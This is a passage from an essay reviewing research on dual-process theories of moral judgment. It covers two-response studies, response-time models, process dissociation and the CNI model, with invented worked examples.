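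*The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports four studies of this kind with moral dilemmas. More than 70% of the utilitarian answers people gave after deliberating matched their first answers, and Bago and De Neys wrote that correction was "the exception rather than the rule". In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) concludes that people who approve of the sacrifice do not need to override a deontological intuition, because their first hunch is already utilitarian. He also cites a 2021 study by Vega and colleagues as finding the same pattern in moral judgment. The pattern also appears outside sacrificial dilemmas. Most people who solve the bat-and-ball problem after deliberating had already given the right answer under the deadline, and Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys draw a similar conclusion from seven studies of economic games in *Intuition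 Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*.

A share above 70% is very hard to reconcile with the corrective model as a general account of how people come to approve of sacrifices, since that model implies a low share. But the share doesn't show whether deliberation makes people more utilitarian overall. In the invented example, approval rises from 65 people to 70, because ten switch towards the sacrifice and five switch away from it. Those who first rejected the sacrifice were also more likely to change their minds (10 of 35, or 29%) than those who first approved (5 of 65, or 8%). So most utilitarian answers could be intuitive while deliberation still pushed people slightly towards the sacrifice. De Neys accepts that there may be a small effect of this kind, which would also fit the very small average effect that Rehren found across 68 studies.

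The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* point out an apparent clash with work by Gawronski and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that cognitive load makes people more reluctant to act at all. The utilitarian answer usually requires action, so load should have made first answers less utilitarian. The notes conclude that we can't accept both studies' conclusions, but the two seem easier to reconcile. Load could make some people too hesitant to approve at first, while most of those who would approve without load still did so. The hesitant people would then switch to approval once the load was gone. Their switches would count as corrections, although they had overcome a reluctance to act and not an aversion to harm. If that happens often, even the minority of apparent corrections overstates the support for Greene's theory.

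The two-response studies have little bearing on Greene's evidence from patients with brain damage, because they show when people reach an answer but not which part of the mind produced it.

### Doubts about the first answer and the second

People may still be able to deliberate a little under a deadline and a memory task. The utilitarian answer only requires comparing five with one, and a second or two might be enough for that. De Neys replies that the original evidence for exclusivity came from the same techniques, usually used one at a time, whereas the two-response studies combine them. He adds that shorter deadlines and harder memory patterns typically didn't change the results. He grants that nobody can prove that participants didn't deliberate, because dual-process theories don't specify how short a deadline or how heavy a load would prevent it.

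That seems a fair reply to people who rely on load and time pressure when the results favour them. But experimenters can't keep making the conditions harsher, because participants still have to read and understand the case, and Isler and Yilmaz found that hurried people gave more answers that looked like confusion. To detect guessing, experimenters can include reversed dilemmas, which ask whether to kill five people to save one. People who are guessing will approve of these sacrifices as often as the usual ones. Białek and De Neys found that people under load rarely approved of the reversed sacrifices, so most of them had understood the stories.

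The objection matters less than it may seem to the question of whether extra time changes verdicts. Suppose the first answers do contain a second or two of deliberation, and that this is all a person needs to see the case for the sacrifice. Greene would then be right that deliberation produces the utilitarian answer, but someone who had already answered would gain little from another minute.

Another problem is that the first answer may influence the second. A participant who has just said she would divert the trolley may repeat that answer to be consistent, or because she sees no reason to think it through again. If so, the method understates how often deliberation changes people's minds. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the final answers with those of a separate group who answer only once, with unlimited time. But the comparison would miss the problem if the first answer's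 influence prevented equal numbers of switches in each direction, because the totals would still match.

Suppose, for example, that without anchoring 55 people would approve twice, 20 would reject twice, 15 would switch to approval and 10 would switch to rejection. Seventy would approve in the end, as in the table, but the share of those 70 who had approved from the start would be 79% instead of 86%. Anchoring can therefore inflate this share without changing the totals. It cannot affect the first answers, though, because no earlier answer precedes them. If the first answers are often utilitarian, that counts against the corrective model however people arrive at the second.

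The most serious difficulty for the hybrid account is measuring the strength of an intuition. If researchers infer that someone's utilitarian intuition was stronger because she gave the utilitarian answer, then the claim that the stronger intuition wins is true by definition. Confidence ratings help a little, because a person who was unsure of her first answer should be more likely to change it. But the ratings come from the same person at nearly the same moment as the answer, and they measure how close the two intuitions were in strength, not how strong each one was.

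A better approach is to strengthen one intuition in a way that researchers can specify before they see the answers. Trémolière and Bonnefon did this in 2014 by raising the number of lives saved. When one death would save thousands rather than a handful, people gave the utilitarian answer without much effort. Kahane similarly weakened the opposing duty and found that people intuitively judge it right to lie to save a life. Both results fit the hybrid account, but neither puts the two intuitions on a common scale, so nobody can yet say how many lives it would take to balance the aversion to pushing someone.

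Without such a scale, the account can accommodate very different results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports experiments with dilemmas meant to arouse intuitions of different strengths. In dilemmas about action, people under high load chose the utilitarian option more often than people under low load, which is the opposite of what Greene's original theory predicts. In dilemmas about inaction, load made no difference. The hybrid account is compatible with both results, but it would also have been compatible with a fall in utilitarian choices if the deontological intuition had turned out to be stronger.

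### Haidt on reasons that come afterwards

The idea that deliberation mostly confirms an answer already in mind is older than the hybrid account. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a theory he called social intuitionism. He argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards to defend them, more like lawyers defending a client than judges looking for the truth.

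Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret. Most people say this was wrong and give reasons, such as the risk of birth defects. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these reasons out, many stick to their verdict and admit that they can't explain it. Haidt inferred that the reasons had never produced the verdict. But Royzman and colleagues later found that many people did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow, so they may have had a reason all along.

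Haidt and De Neys agree that a person's first answer is usually her last. They also agree about when deliberation is likely to make a difference, since Haidt allowed that people can reason their way out of an intuition when it is weak and they have capacity to spare. They differ over how emotional the intuitions are. Koop's *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* groups Haidt with those who explain moral decisions largely by emotion. In the hybrid account, one of the two intuitions is a quick grasp that five is more than one, which need not be emotional.

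They also differ over what people do when they deliberate. Haidt thinks they mostly search for justifications. De Neys and his colleagues regard that as one possibility among several, and the two-response studies don't show which view is right. A participant who gives the same answer twice may have spent the interval looking for excuses, or she may have reconsidered the case fairly. To tell which, researchers would need to know what she was thinking in between, or to give her a good argument against her first answer and see whether she responds to it.

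That last test matters especially for Haidt, because he thought that people change their moral views mainly through one another. A friend's argument, or just her disapproval, can arouse a new intuition that a person would not have reached alone. Participants in a two-response study think by themselves, with no new information. Haidt would expect most of them to repeat their first answer, even if many would change it after a conversation.

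## The single-process view and what response times can show

Greene and De Neys both treat a moral dilemma as a conflict between two responses. Other psychologists doubt that the conflict involves two kinds of thinking. On the single-process view, a person facing the footbridge case weighs everything that seems relevant to her, including the five lives, the man's life and the horror of pushing him, and answers once one side clearly outweighs the other. The more evenly balanced the considerations are, the longer she takes, whichever answer she gives.

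The single-process view explains slow answers without any override. In Greene's corrective model, people approve of the sacrifice slowly because they must first overcome an aversion. On the single-process view, people approve slowly when they find the case a close call and quickly when they see little against the sacrifice. Response times therefore looked like a good way to choose between the views, and for some years they seemed to support Greene.

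### The slow approvals of 2001

In the 2001 imaging study, Greene's group predicted that people would take longer when their answer went against their emotional response, as they do in the Stroop task when they override an automatic response. Response times in the second experiment seemed to support this. Participants took markedly longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and longer than they took to judge other kinds of dilemma.

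McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) examined the same response times dilemma by dilemma in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*. In a few of the personal dilemmas, fewer than 5% of participants approved of the action, and the rest rejected it quickly because there was so little reason to approve. When McGuire and colleagues left these dilemmas out, participants were no longer slower to approve of a personal harm than to reject it. The only remaining difference was that they took longer over personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, whatever they answered.

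A few bad cases can produce such a result, as an invented example shows. Ten people judge two cases. The first is a real dilemma, which five approve and five reject, all after 7 seconds. In the second, an employee wants to kill a boss he dislikes, and all ten reject this after 4 seconds. Approvals take 7 seconds on average and rejections take 5, because ten of the fifteen rejections came from the second case. In the dilemma itself, approving took no longer than rejecting.

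In his reply, Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and agreed that his effect was an artifact, but he did not accept that the dual-process theory now lacked support. He argued that McGuire and colleagues had confused the theory with his provisional distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and had ignored newer evidence, including his load experiment, which used only dilemmas that divide people. That was a fair reply, but as he acknowledged, he still had to explain why utilitarian judgments don't take longer if the theory is right.

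In the load experiment, when participants were not under cognitive load, people who approved often were quicker to approve than to reject, while the others were slower to approve. The more often a person approved, the faster her approvals were. Greene attributed this to an additional process, but a single process would produce much the same pattern.

### How evidence accumulation works

Psychologists often describe simple choices, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving or which snack to buy, as the accumulation of evidence. The best-known model of this kind is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person takes in evidence bit by bit, with some randomness, until the balance in favour of one answer reaches a threshold. The drift rate is how fast, and in which direction, the balance moves on average.

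In a simplified version, suppose considerations occur to Anna one at a time, and each moves a marker one step towards either approving of the sacrifice or rejecting it. She answers as soon as the marker is three steps from where it started. Each consideration has an 80% chance of favouring the sacrifice in the switch case and a 50% chance in the footbridge case. Ben is more troubled by harming people, so his chances are 50% in the switch case and 20% in the footbridge case.

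| Person | Case | Chance that a consideration favours the sacrifice | How often the person approves | Average steps to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Switch | 80% | 98% | 4.8 |
| Anna | Footbridge | 50% | 50% | 9.0 |
| Ben | Switch | 50% | 50% | 9.0 |
| Ben | Footbridge | 20% | 2% | 4.8 |

Within any one case, Anna's approvals and rejections take the same number of steps on average, because the marker starts midway between the thresholds. But most of her approvals come from the switch case, which she finds easy, and nearly all her rejections come from the footbridge case, which she finds hard. Across both cases, she takes an average of 6.2 steps to approve and 8.9 to reject. For Ben, these averages are reversed. He is slow to approve because he approves mainly when the decision is close, not because he is overriding anything.

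A group's average response times depend on who is in it. With three people like Ben for every one like Anna, approvals take an average of 7.6 steps and rejections 6.5, and an experimenter might well conclude that approval takes extra effort. With three people like Anna for every one like Ben, the result is reversed and rejections take longer.

Anna resembles the frequent approvers in Greene's load experiment, and Ben resembles the infrequent ones. On this view, people who lean towards approval should also be slower to reject, but Greene found no such correlation. He had only 82 participants, and frequent approvers give few rejections to average, so he could easily have missed it.

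Researchers have also tried to observe accumulation as it happens. Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson (2014), in *Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations*, used a model in which the speed of accumulation depends on which option the person is looking at. In an earlier experiment, they had tracked participants' eyes during moral choices and timed the request for an answer based on where each participant had been looking. Participants chose the alternative that the experimenters had randomly picked beforehand 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This small difference suggests that some people's leanings move back and forth before they answer, and that when they stop can affect their verdict. Someone with two competing processes might waver in the same way, so the experiment supports accumulation without ruling out Greene's theory.

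### Comparing answers that are equally likely

Since unlikely answers tend to be slow, a fair test has to compare approvals and rejections that were equally likely. Jonathan Baron, Burcu Gürçay and two colleagues worked out a way to do this in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012). The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Baron's group treated approval as the "correct" answer, purely for convenience. Each person gets a score *A* for how readily she approves of sacrifices, and each dilemma gets a score *D* for how hard it is to approve of. The probability that she approves is

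*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*A* − *D*))

which is 50% when *A* equals *D*, about 73% when *A* is one unit higher, and about 27% when it is one unit lower.

The corrective model predicts that approvals will be slower even when *A* equals *D*, because some of them come from people who had to overcome an initial aversion. Baron's group proposed what they call the conflict model instead, in which both answers compete on equal terms from the start. It predicts equal times when *A* equals *D*. As the two scores move apart, the likelier answer should get faster and the less likely one slower. The simplified model above doesn't produce this divergence, but a drift-diffusion model does if the drift rate varies from one judgment to the next.

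Baron and Gürçay (2017), in *A meta-analysis of response-time tests of the sequential two-systems model*, applied the method to 26 experiments. Many of these used Greene's dilemmas. Others used more realistic cases, such as setting small fires in a redwood forest to prevent a large one, or cases about breaking a rule, such as lying under oath to save an innocent person from conviction. For each experiment they fitted the equation

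log(time) = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*A* − *D*) + *b*₂*U* + *b*₃(*A* − *D*)*U*

where *U* is 1 for an approval and −1 for a rejection. The coefficient *b*₂ shows whether approvals are slower when *A* equals *D*. On average it was 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.019. The gap between approvals and rejections is twice *b*₂, so the interval allows approvals to take at most about 4% longer, which on a ten-second judgment is less than half a second.

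This is strong evidence against the corrective model as a general account of how people judge dilemmas, though Baron and Gürçay grant that it may fit a few dilemmas. Results varied across experiments, some favouring the corrective model and some the reverse, but the variation was no longer significant after Baron and Gürçay removed one outlier. The Rasch model is also crude, since it places every person and every dilemma on a single scale. But the resulting error would have to be large, and in the same direction across many experiments, to hide a general slowing of approvals.

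Computer mouse movements lead to the same conclusion. If people first lean towards rejecting the sacrifice and then correct themselves, the pointer should start towards "no" and turn towards "yes" more often than the reverse. Gürçay and Baron (2017), in *Challenges for the sequential two-system model of moral judgement*, found no general difference in how often the two kinds of turn occurred. Koop's earlier study of mouse movements had not found one either.

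One result of the meta-analysis fits Greene's view better. People who approved of more sacrifices were slightly slower across all their answers, including rejections. Baron and Gürçay reproduced this in a simulated drift-diffusion process by having such people require more evidence before answering. They suggest that reflective people come to favour utilitarian answers over the years, through education or by questioning the rules they grew up with, rather than by correcting themselves during the experiment. That would also explain why people who reason well tend to give more weight to saving lives.

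### What a slow answer can mean

A person may be slow because she is deliberating, but also because she reads slowly, the story is long, she is cautious, or she rarely gives that answer. Moore, Clark and Kane found that people took longer over impersonal dilemmas than personal ones, the opposite of what McGuire and colleagues had found in Greene's data. The slowest answers were rejections of impersonal harm. Quinlan and Cohen see no obvious explanation for this in the dual-process theory, in which impersonal cases arouse little emotion. It makes sense if people give unusual answers more slowly, since most people approve of harms such as diverting the trolley. Comparisons of fast and slow cooperators in economic games are also hard to interpret, because response times can differ for reasons other than deliberation.

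Even when one person judges a single dilemma, slow approvals don't prove that she overrode anything. Suppose a woman in the simplified model is generally reluctant to intervene, so her marker starts one step nearer to rejection, and the considerations are evenly balanced. She will approve a third of the time, after 10.7 steps on average, and reject two-thirds of the time, after 6.7. Her approvals are rarer and slower than her rejections, as the corrective model predicts, even though she weighs every consideration in the same way.

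Equal response times also don't prove that there is only one process, since two processes could start together and take equally long. Baron and Gürçay make this point and add that one process might still need more mental resources than the other. Their result counts against the claim that people reach a deontological answer first and then correct it. Greene took roughly this position in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), where he dropped the claim that the two processes differ in speed but still held that there are two.

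### Cohen and Ahn's value-based account

In most accumulation models, researchers estimate the drift rate from people's choices and response times, then use it to explain those same choices and times. In 2016 Dale Cohen and M. Ahn tried to avoid this circularity by measuring separately how much people value what is at stake.

They and later colleagues asked participants to rate the personal value of hundreds of people, animals and objects. A chimpanzee was set at 1,000, so something worth twice as much to the participant should get 2,000. Ratings differ, so each item has a spread of values. In the model, a person facing a dilemma draws a value at random for each option, moves a step towards the option with the higher value, and repeats this until she reaches a threshold. If an astronaut's value came out higher than a thief's in 80% of draws, the choice between them would be like Anna's in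 the switch case. If the two spreads overlapped almost completely, each value would come out higher in about half of the draws, and answers would be slow and inconsistent.

Cohen and Quinlan report in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* that the model accounts for about 90% of the variation in both verdicts and response times. This is impressive because the model's main input comes from ratings, not from the choices it predicts. The overlap in value also predicts verdicts and response times far better than the number of lives saved does, which is less surprising because the potential victims in these dilemmas range from thieves to astronauts.

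The switch and footbridge cases are harder for the account, since the people at risk are anonymous strangers in both and their value should be the same. Cohen and Quinlan attribute the difference to a bias towards inaction. They compare the decision to a foot race between the group in danger and the bystander, in which the loser dies. The bias can give the bystander a head start or make him run faster throughout.

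The two kinds of bias affect response times differently. If people usually started closer to rejecting the sacrifice, approvals should be slower than rejections even when both are equally likely, but Baron and Gürçay found no such difference on average. A bias in the drift, the rate at which evidence builds toward one answer, would fit their result more easily. In either case, Cohen and Quinlan have to infer the bias from people's answers, so the value ratings alone don't explain why people judge pushing to be worse than using a switch.

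Cohen and Quinlan call the whole process consequentialist, because people are trying to bring about the outcome they value more. This is a loose use of the word. A mother who lets five strangers die to save her own child has chosen the outcome she values more, but a utilitarian would say she chose wrongly.

### The charge that the dual-process theory cannot be falsified

In their December 2025 critique, the same two psychologists name the three assumptions they think researchers make when they infer reasoning from verdicts.

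The exclusivity assumption is that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning. It fails if somebody answers at random or decides by asking what a kind person would do. De Neys objects to a different kind of exclusivity, which concerns the answers that intuition can produce.

The prescriptive assumption is that each kind of reasoning always leads to its own verdict. It fails if a utilitarian refuses to push the man because she expects that his body would not stop the trolley, or that people would be afraid to stand on bridges afterwards.

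The infallibility assumption is that nobody makes a mistake in reasoning or in answering. Quinlan and Cohen argue that if this were true and a dilemma aroused no emotion, everyone would choose the option that saves more lives, but choices are never unanimous. Even in the switch case, about a fifth of the visitors Awad and colleagues surveyed would not divert the trolley.

Greene can answer that the switch case arouses a weaker aversion. But then he needs a way to measure the aversion without looking at the verdicts, and Quinlan and Cohen complain that researchers have no such measure. If a distracting task fails to reduce approval of a sacrifice, a defender of the dual-process view can say that the dilemma didn't arouse enough emotion. Quinlan and Cohen end by asking which pattern of data every dual-process theorist would accept as a refutation.

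Quinlan and Cohen would like researchers to call the two answers "Option A" and "Option B" and see what remains to be explained. Their example is an experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, who told participants that five mice would get a painful but harmless shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse. When the shock machine and caged mice were in the laboratory, 16% did not press the button. When participants only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it. Bostyn's group treated the answers as products of consequentialist and deontological reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen say that a single process with a shift in people's readiness to act would explain the difference. It would, but this mostly restates the finding until someone explains why real mice make people readier to act.

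### How a dual-process theorist can reply

Greene's side can give up the infallibility assumption without weakening its case much. Suppose that 10% of people press the wrong button, and that deliberation raises the proportion who really approve from 50% to 60%. The experimenter will see a rise from 50% to 58%. Random mistakes shrink the effect but could not have created it.

Mistakes are more misleading when the experiment causes them. Suppose 80% of people approve of an action whether or not they are distracted, but 10% press the wrong button normally and 20% do when distracted. Measured approval will fall from 74% to 68% under distraction, which looks like support for Greene's theory although nobody's moral judgment has changed. Researchers can check for this by including dilemmas in which most people reject the action, where extra mistakes would raise approval instead.

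Exclusivity, in Quinlan and Cohen's sense, is also less of a problem than it appears. Patil and colleagues stress that the two processes in the dual-process model operate independently, so more of one need not mean less of the other, which is why they used process dissociation. Quinlan and Cohen object that this calculation still assumes that each tendency, when engaged, produces its own verdict without error. The calculation does assume this, but an estimate that ignores some errors can still be useful if the errors are few or about the same for everyone.

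The corrective version of the theory made a definite prediction about speed, which Greene withdrew after it failed when tested. Quinlan and Cohen's complaint about falsification applies better to the theory that is left. Without a claim about speed, dual-process theorists have to say in advance which dilemmas arouse a strong aversion and what should happen when something weakens it. The studies of patients with brain damage come closest to testing this, because if people with blunted emotions had been no more willing to push the man, that would have been strong evidence against Greene's theory.

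The best reply, though, is to accept that people accumulate evidence and ask where the evidence comes from. A drift-diffusion model describes how considerations add up to an answer, but not where they originate. One system could supply the aversion to pushing and another the understanding that five is more than one, with both contributing to the same running total. Amitai Shenhav and Greene have proposed something similar, in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines emotional responses with explicit reasoning into an "all things considered" judgment. On this reading, the bias towards inaction that Cohen and Quinlan add for the footbridge case may be the same aversion Greene describes.

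If so, the two views are closer than their defenders suggest. On both views, people weigh competing considerations and answer slowly when the balance is close. The remaining disagreement is whether the considerations come from separate processes, and response times can't settle that.

### What a single process implies about more time

Accumulation models also differ from Greene's original prediction about deliberation. If people who take more time are waiting for more evidence before answering, extra thought makes each person more consistent in the direction they already leaned. In the simplified model, waiting for more evidence means moving the thresholds from three steps to five. Someone for whom each consideration has a 60% chance of favouring the sacrifice will then approve 88% of the time instead of 77%, and someone for whom the chance is 40% will approve 12% of the time instead of 23%.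 In a mixed group these changes could cancel out, which would fit the tiny average effect that Rehren found.

The two-response studies don't yet separate this prediction from Greene's. According to Quinlan and Cohen's summary of Bago and De Neys, participants approved of the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases, rejected it both times in about 10%, and moved from rejecting to approving in about 11%, which leaves about 5% in which they moved the other way. Both Greene's model and a single process would predict this net shift towards approval, the latter because approval was already the more common answer. A better test would use dilemmas in which most people reject the sacrifice. There the corrective model predicts that approval will rise with more time, while a single process that only gathers more evidence predicts that it will fall.

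The single-process prediction assumes that later considerations resemble earlier ones, but they may not. Baron and Gürçay suggest that people take in different aspects of a case in different orders, depending on the dilemma and how the experimenter presents it. A person who first notices the number of lives and later pictures the push could become less willing to sacrifice as she thinks, while someone who notices the push first could become more willing.

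## The view that deliberation strengthens respect for moral norms, and how it is measured

People who think longer about the footbridge case may think of more reasons not to push. Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues argue that thinking about reasons can make people more responsive to moral norms, such as the rules against killing and torture. Greene had attributed this responsiveness to quick emotion. Gawronski's evidence depends on a method for separating concern about norms from other causes of the same verdict, so the dispute over his conclusion is largely about that method.

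### What a standard dilemma cannot separate

Suppose 50% of people approve of a sacrifice when they answer quickly, and 60% approve after thinking about it. The increase could come from more concern for the number of lives, less concern for the rule against killing, or more willingness to intervene in general. Greene's account of deliberation predicts more concern for the number of lives, but a standard dilemma can't distinguish this from the other two explanations.

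Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, imagine two people who would both divert the trolley. One would do it to save five people but not to save one, while the other would do it in either case. Both give the utilitarian answer to the standard dilemma, although the second person's answer does not depend on how many people she saves.

### Process dissociation

Paul Conway adapted process dissociation from a procedure that Jacoby published in 1991. In *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, he argues that aversion to harm and evaluation of outcomes can both contribute to a single judgment. He therefore estimates them separately, using matched pairs of cases in which the same harm leads to a better overall outcome in one version but not in the other.

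The calculation assumes that with probability *U* a person's answer follows the outcomes, so she accepts harm that pays and rejects harm that does not. If her answer doesn't follow the outcomes, then with probability *D* she rejects the harm in both versions. Otherwise she accepts it in both. It follows that

rejection when harm does not pay = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

rejection when harm pays = (1 − *U*)*D*

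Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. Dividing the second line by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. The following example uses invented figures.

| Condition | Reject harm that does not pay | Reject harm that pays | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Load changes one answer | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Load makes people guess on a fifth of answers | 74% | 42% | 0.32 | 0.62 |

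In the second row, 40% of people reject the sacrifice in the standard dilemmas with or without load. Both tendencies still fall, because under load more people accept harm whose benefits do not outweigh it. In the third row, people think about the dilemmas as before but answer a fifth of them by tossing a coin. This also lowers *U*, and lowers *D* by less. We would therefore expect *U* to fall under load if load interferes with weighing outcomes, but also if it only makes people careless.

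Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, found that cognitive load lowered *U* and left *D* unaffected. In another study, they made the harm more vivid to increase people's empathy, which raised *D* and left *U* unaffected. These results are among the best evidence for Greene's pairing of outcomes with deliberation and norms with emotion, because each manipulation changed only the tendency he would expect. Carelessness might explain the load result, but it would not explain the effect of vividness.

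Other results from process dissociation fit Greene's theory less well. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that people who do well on arithmetic puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem have a higher *U* but not a higher *D*, while people who do well on tests of logic are higher on both. Logical reflection therefore went with more concern for both sides of the dilemma. These results, too, are only correlations between people.

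### The four versions in the CNI model

Process dissociation still confounds respect for norms with reluctance to act. A person who hates to intervene will reject harm whether or not it leads to a better outcome, and so will have a high *D* even with no respect for norms. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, addressed this by adding versions of the dilemmas in which a norm requires people to act. Their CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and general preference for inaction (*I*).

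*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) criticises the model and describes several of its scenarios. In one, torture might make a police suspect talk. He has kidnapped children in one version and stolen paintings in the other.

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | Torture the suspect to find the children | Torture the suspect to find the paintings |
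| A norm requires acting | Stop a partner who is torturing him over the paintings | Stop a partner who is torturing him over the children |

The standard dilemma is in the top left. Someone who cares only about outcomes will act in the left column but not the right. Someone who cares only about norms will act in the bottom row but not the top. Someone who simply dislikes intervening will not act in any of the four.

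In the model, a person's answer follows the consequences with probability *C*. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. Let *E* stand for the chance that she acts although neither consequences nor norms have moved her, so *E* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). Then the probabilities of approving the action are

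norm forbids, more good than harm: *C* + *E*

norm forbids, more harm than good: *E*

norm requires, more good than harm: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *E*

norm requires, more harm than good: (1 − *C*)*N* + *E*

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, did not ask 549 of their participants to think about reasons. These participants approved of the action in 41%, 15%, 83% and 56% of dilemmas of the four kinds, in the order above. Approval rises by 26 or 27 points when acting does more good than harm, so *C* is about 0.26. It rises by 41 or 42 points when a norm requires the action instead of forbidding it, and dividing this by 1 − *C* gives an *N* of about 0.56. *E* is 15%, which makes *I* about 0.54, a very slight preference for doing nothing.

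Researchers normally use software to find the values that best fit all four percentages, and then report whether the model fits. This test is easy to pass because there are four percentages and three unknowns. Apart from ruling out impossible values, the model requires only that consequences matter equally in the two rows.

### What load and time pressure did to the three estimates

Gawronski and colleagues ran two load experiments with the new dilemmas. As Greene would predict, people under load approved less often of the standard sacrifice. But *C* and *N* did not change, and *I* went up. Dale and Gawronski conclude that load made people more reluctant to act but did not change how much they considered the consequences.

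This contradicts the earlier result more sharply than it may seem. Under the CNI model's equations, *U* equals *C*, and *D* equals *N* + (1 − *N*)*I*. If load only made people more reluctant to act, process dissociation should have shown a higher *D* and the same *U*. Conway and Gawronski found a lower *U* and the same *D*, so adding the third estimate doesn't account for their finding. The two sets of studies used different dilemmas, which may be why their results differ.

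The experimenters also tried to engage participants' emotions by making them more personally involved. When participants were asked whether they would perform the action themselves, instead of whether it was acceptable, *I* rose and *N* fell. If respect for norms came from a quick emotional response to harm, as Greene's theory suggests, *N* should have risen.

A defender of Greene can reply that his "deontological" response is the reluctance that *I* measures, and that people under load have trouble suppressing it. Dale and Gawronski accept that this would account for the effects of load and personal involvement on *I*. They object that it can't account for an experiment in which a happy mood lowered *N* but didn't change *I*, since that effect is usually explained by happiness dulling the emotional response to harm. The objection is good if happiness works only by dulling that response.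 But happy people may take rules less seriously for some other reason, in which case the experiment would be little evidence about Greene's theory.

The results for time pressure are also mixed. According to Ng and colleagues, one study found that it lowered *C* and left *N* and *I* unchanged, as Greene would expect. In a follow-up, Kroneisen and a colleague found that telling people to deliberate did not significantly change *C*. People who took longer to answer had a higher *N*, but they may differ from faster people in many ways. Another study used process dissociation and found that time pressure lowered *D* among religious people and did not affect *U*, which suggests that religious people need some time to apply their principles.

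### Thinking about reasons

Load and time pressure change how much people can think. Ng and colleagues tested whether it also matters what they think about. Participants judged 48 dilemmas, made up of 12 scenarios based on real events, each in the four versions. In the first two experiments, the researchers told half of the participants to go with their gut reaction and said they would not have to justify it. They told the other half to think carefully about reasons that would justify their answers, and said they would have to explain some of those answers at the end.

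The first experiment recruited Americans online, and the second tested American students in a laboratory. The third recruited people in Britain and added a group who had to pause to think about their gut reactions, but not about reasons. The second and third were preregistered, meaning the experimenters publicly committed to a plan before collecting data.

| Experiment | Instruction | People | *C* | *N* | *I* |
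|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gut reaction | 83 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Think about reasons | 82 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Gut reaction | 128 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Think about reasons | 121 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Gut reaction | 164 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Think about gut reactions | 174 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Think about reasons | 165 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons had a higher *N* than people who went with their gut reaction. The difference in *C* was significant only in the second experiment. *I* went down slightly in the first experiment and up in the second, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. Thinking about gut reactions had no detectable effect on *N*. When Ng and colleagues pooled all 917 participants, thinking about reasons raised *N* from 0.56 to 0.61, while *C* stayed at 0.26 and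 *I* at 0.54.

They put the pooled effect on *N* at 0.31 standard deviations, but approval changed by only about two percentage points in each type of dilemma. Thinking about reasons lowered approval from 41% to 39% in the standard dilemmas, and from 15% to 13% where the forbidden action also did more harm than good. Where a norm required the action, approval rose from 83% to 85% and from 56% to 58%. These small changes add up to a higher *N* because they all go in the direction that the norms favour. The difference was not significant on the standard dilemmas alone, so an experimenter who had used only trolley-type cases would have concluded that thinking about reasons has no effect.

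The results also give little support to the claim that *more* deliberation strengthens respect for norms. In the third experiment, the group thinking about reasons took about 22 minutes over the 48 dilemmas, and the gut-reaction group finished less than a minute sooner. Both groups spent nearly half a minute on each dilemma, including reading, so the gut-reaction condition did not contrast much with deliberation. The experiments compared different things to think about, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not check what participants thought, because asking the gut-reaction groups might have prompted them to look for reasons.

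These results are somewhat hard to explain with Haidt's theory. If people only find reasons afterwards to defend an answer they already have, looking for reasons should not change the answer. But he could point to studies by Stanley and colleagues, in which people who judged a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for or against their choice seldom changed their minds. Perhaps reasons can influence a judgment while someone is still forming it, but much less once she has committed to it.

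Ng and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher *N*. People who look for reasons may better appreciate why the norms matter, for example because breaking them has wider effects. Or they may choose whatever they can most easily defend to others. I put considerable weight on the second explanation, because other studies have found that people think better of those who follow norms than of those who maximise outcomes. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, only the participants told to think about reasons expected to explain themselves. An experiment in which people thought about reasons but knew that nobody would see them would help to decide between the two.

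### What Baron and Goodwin object to

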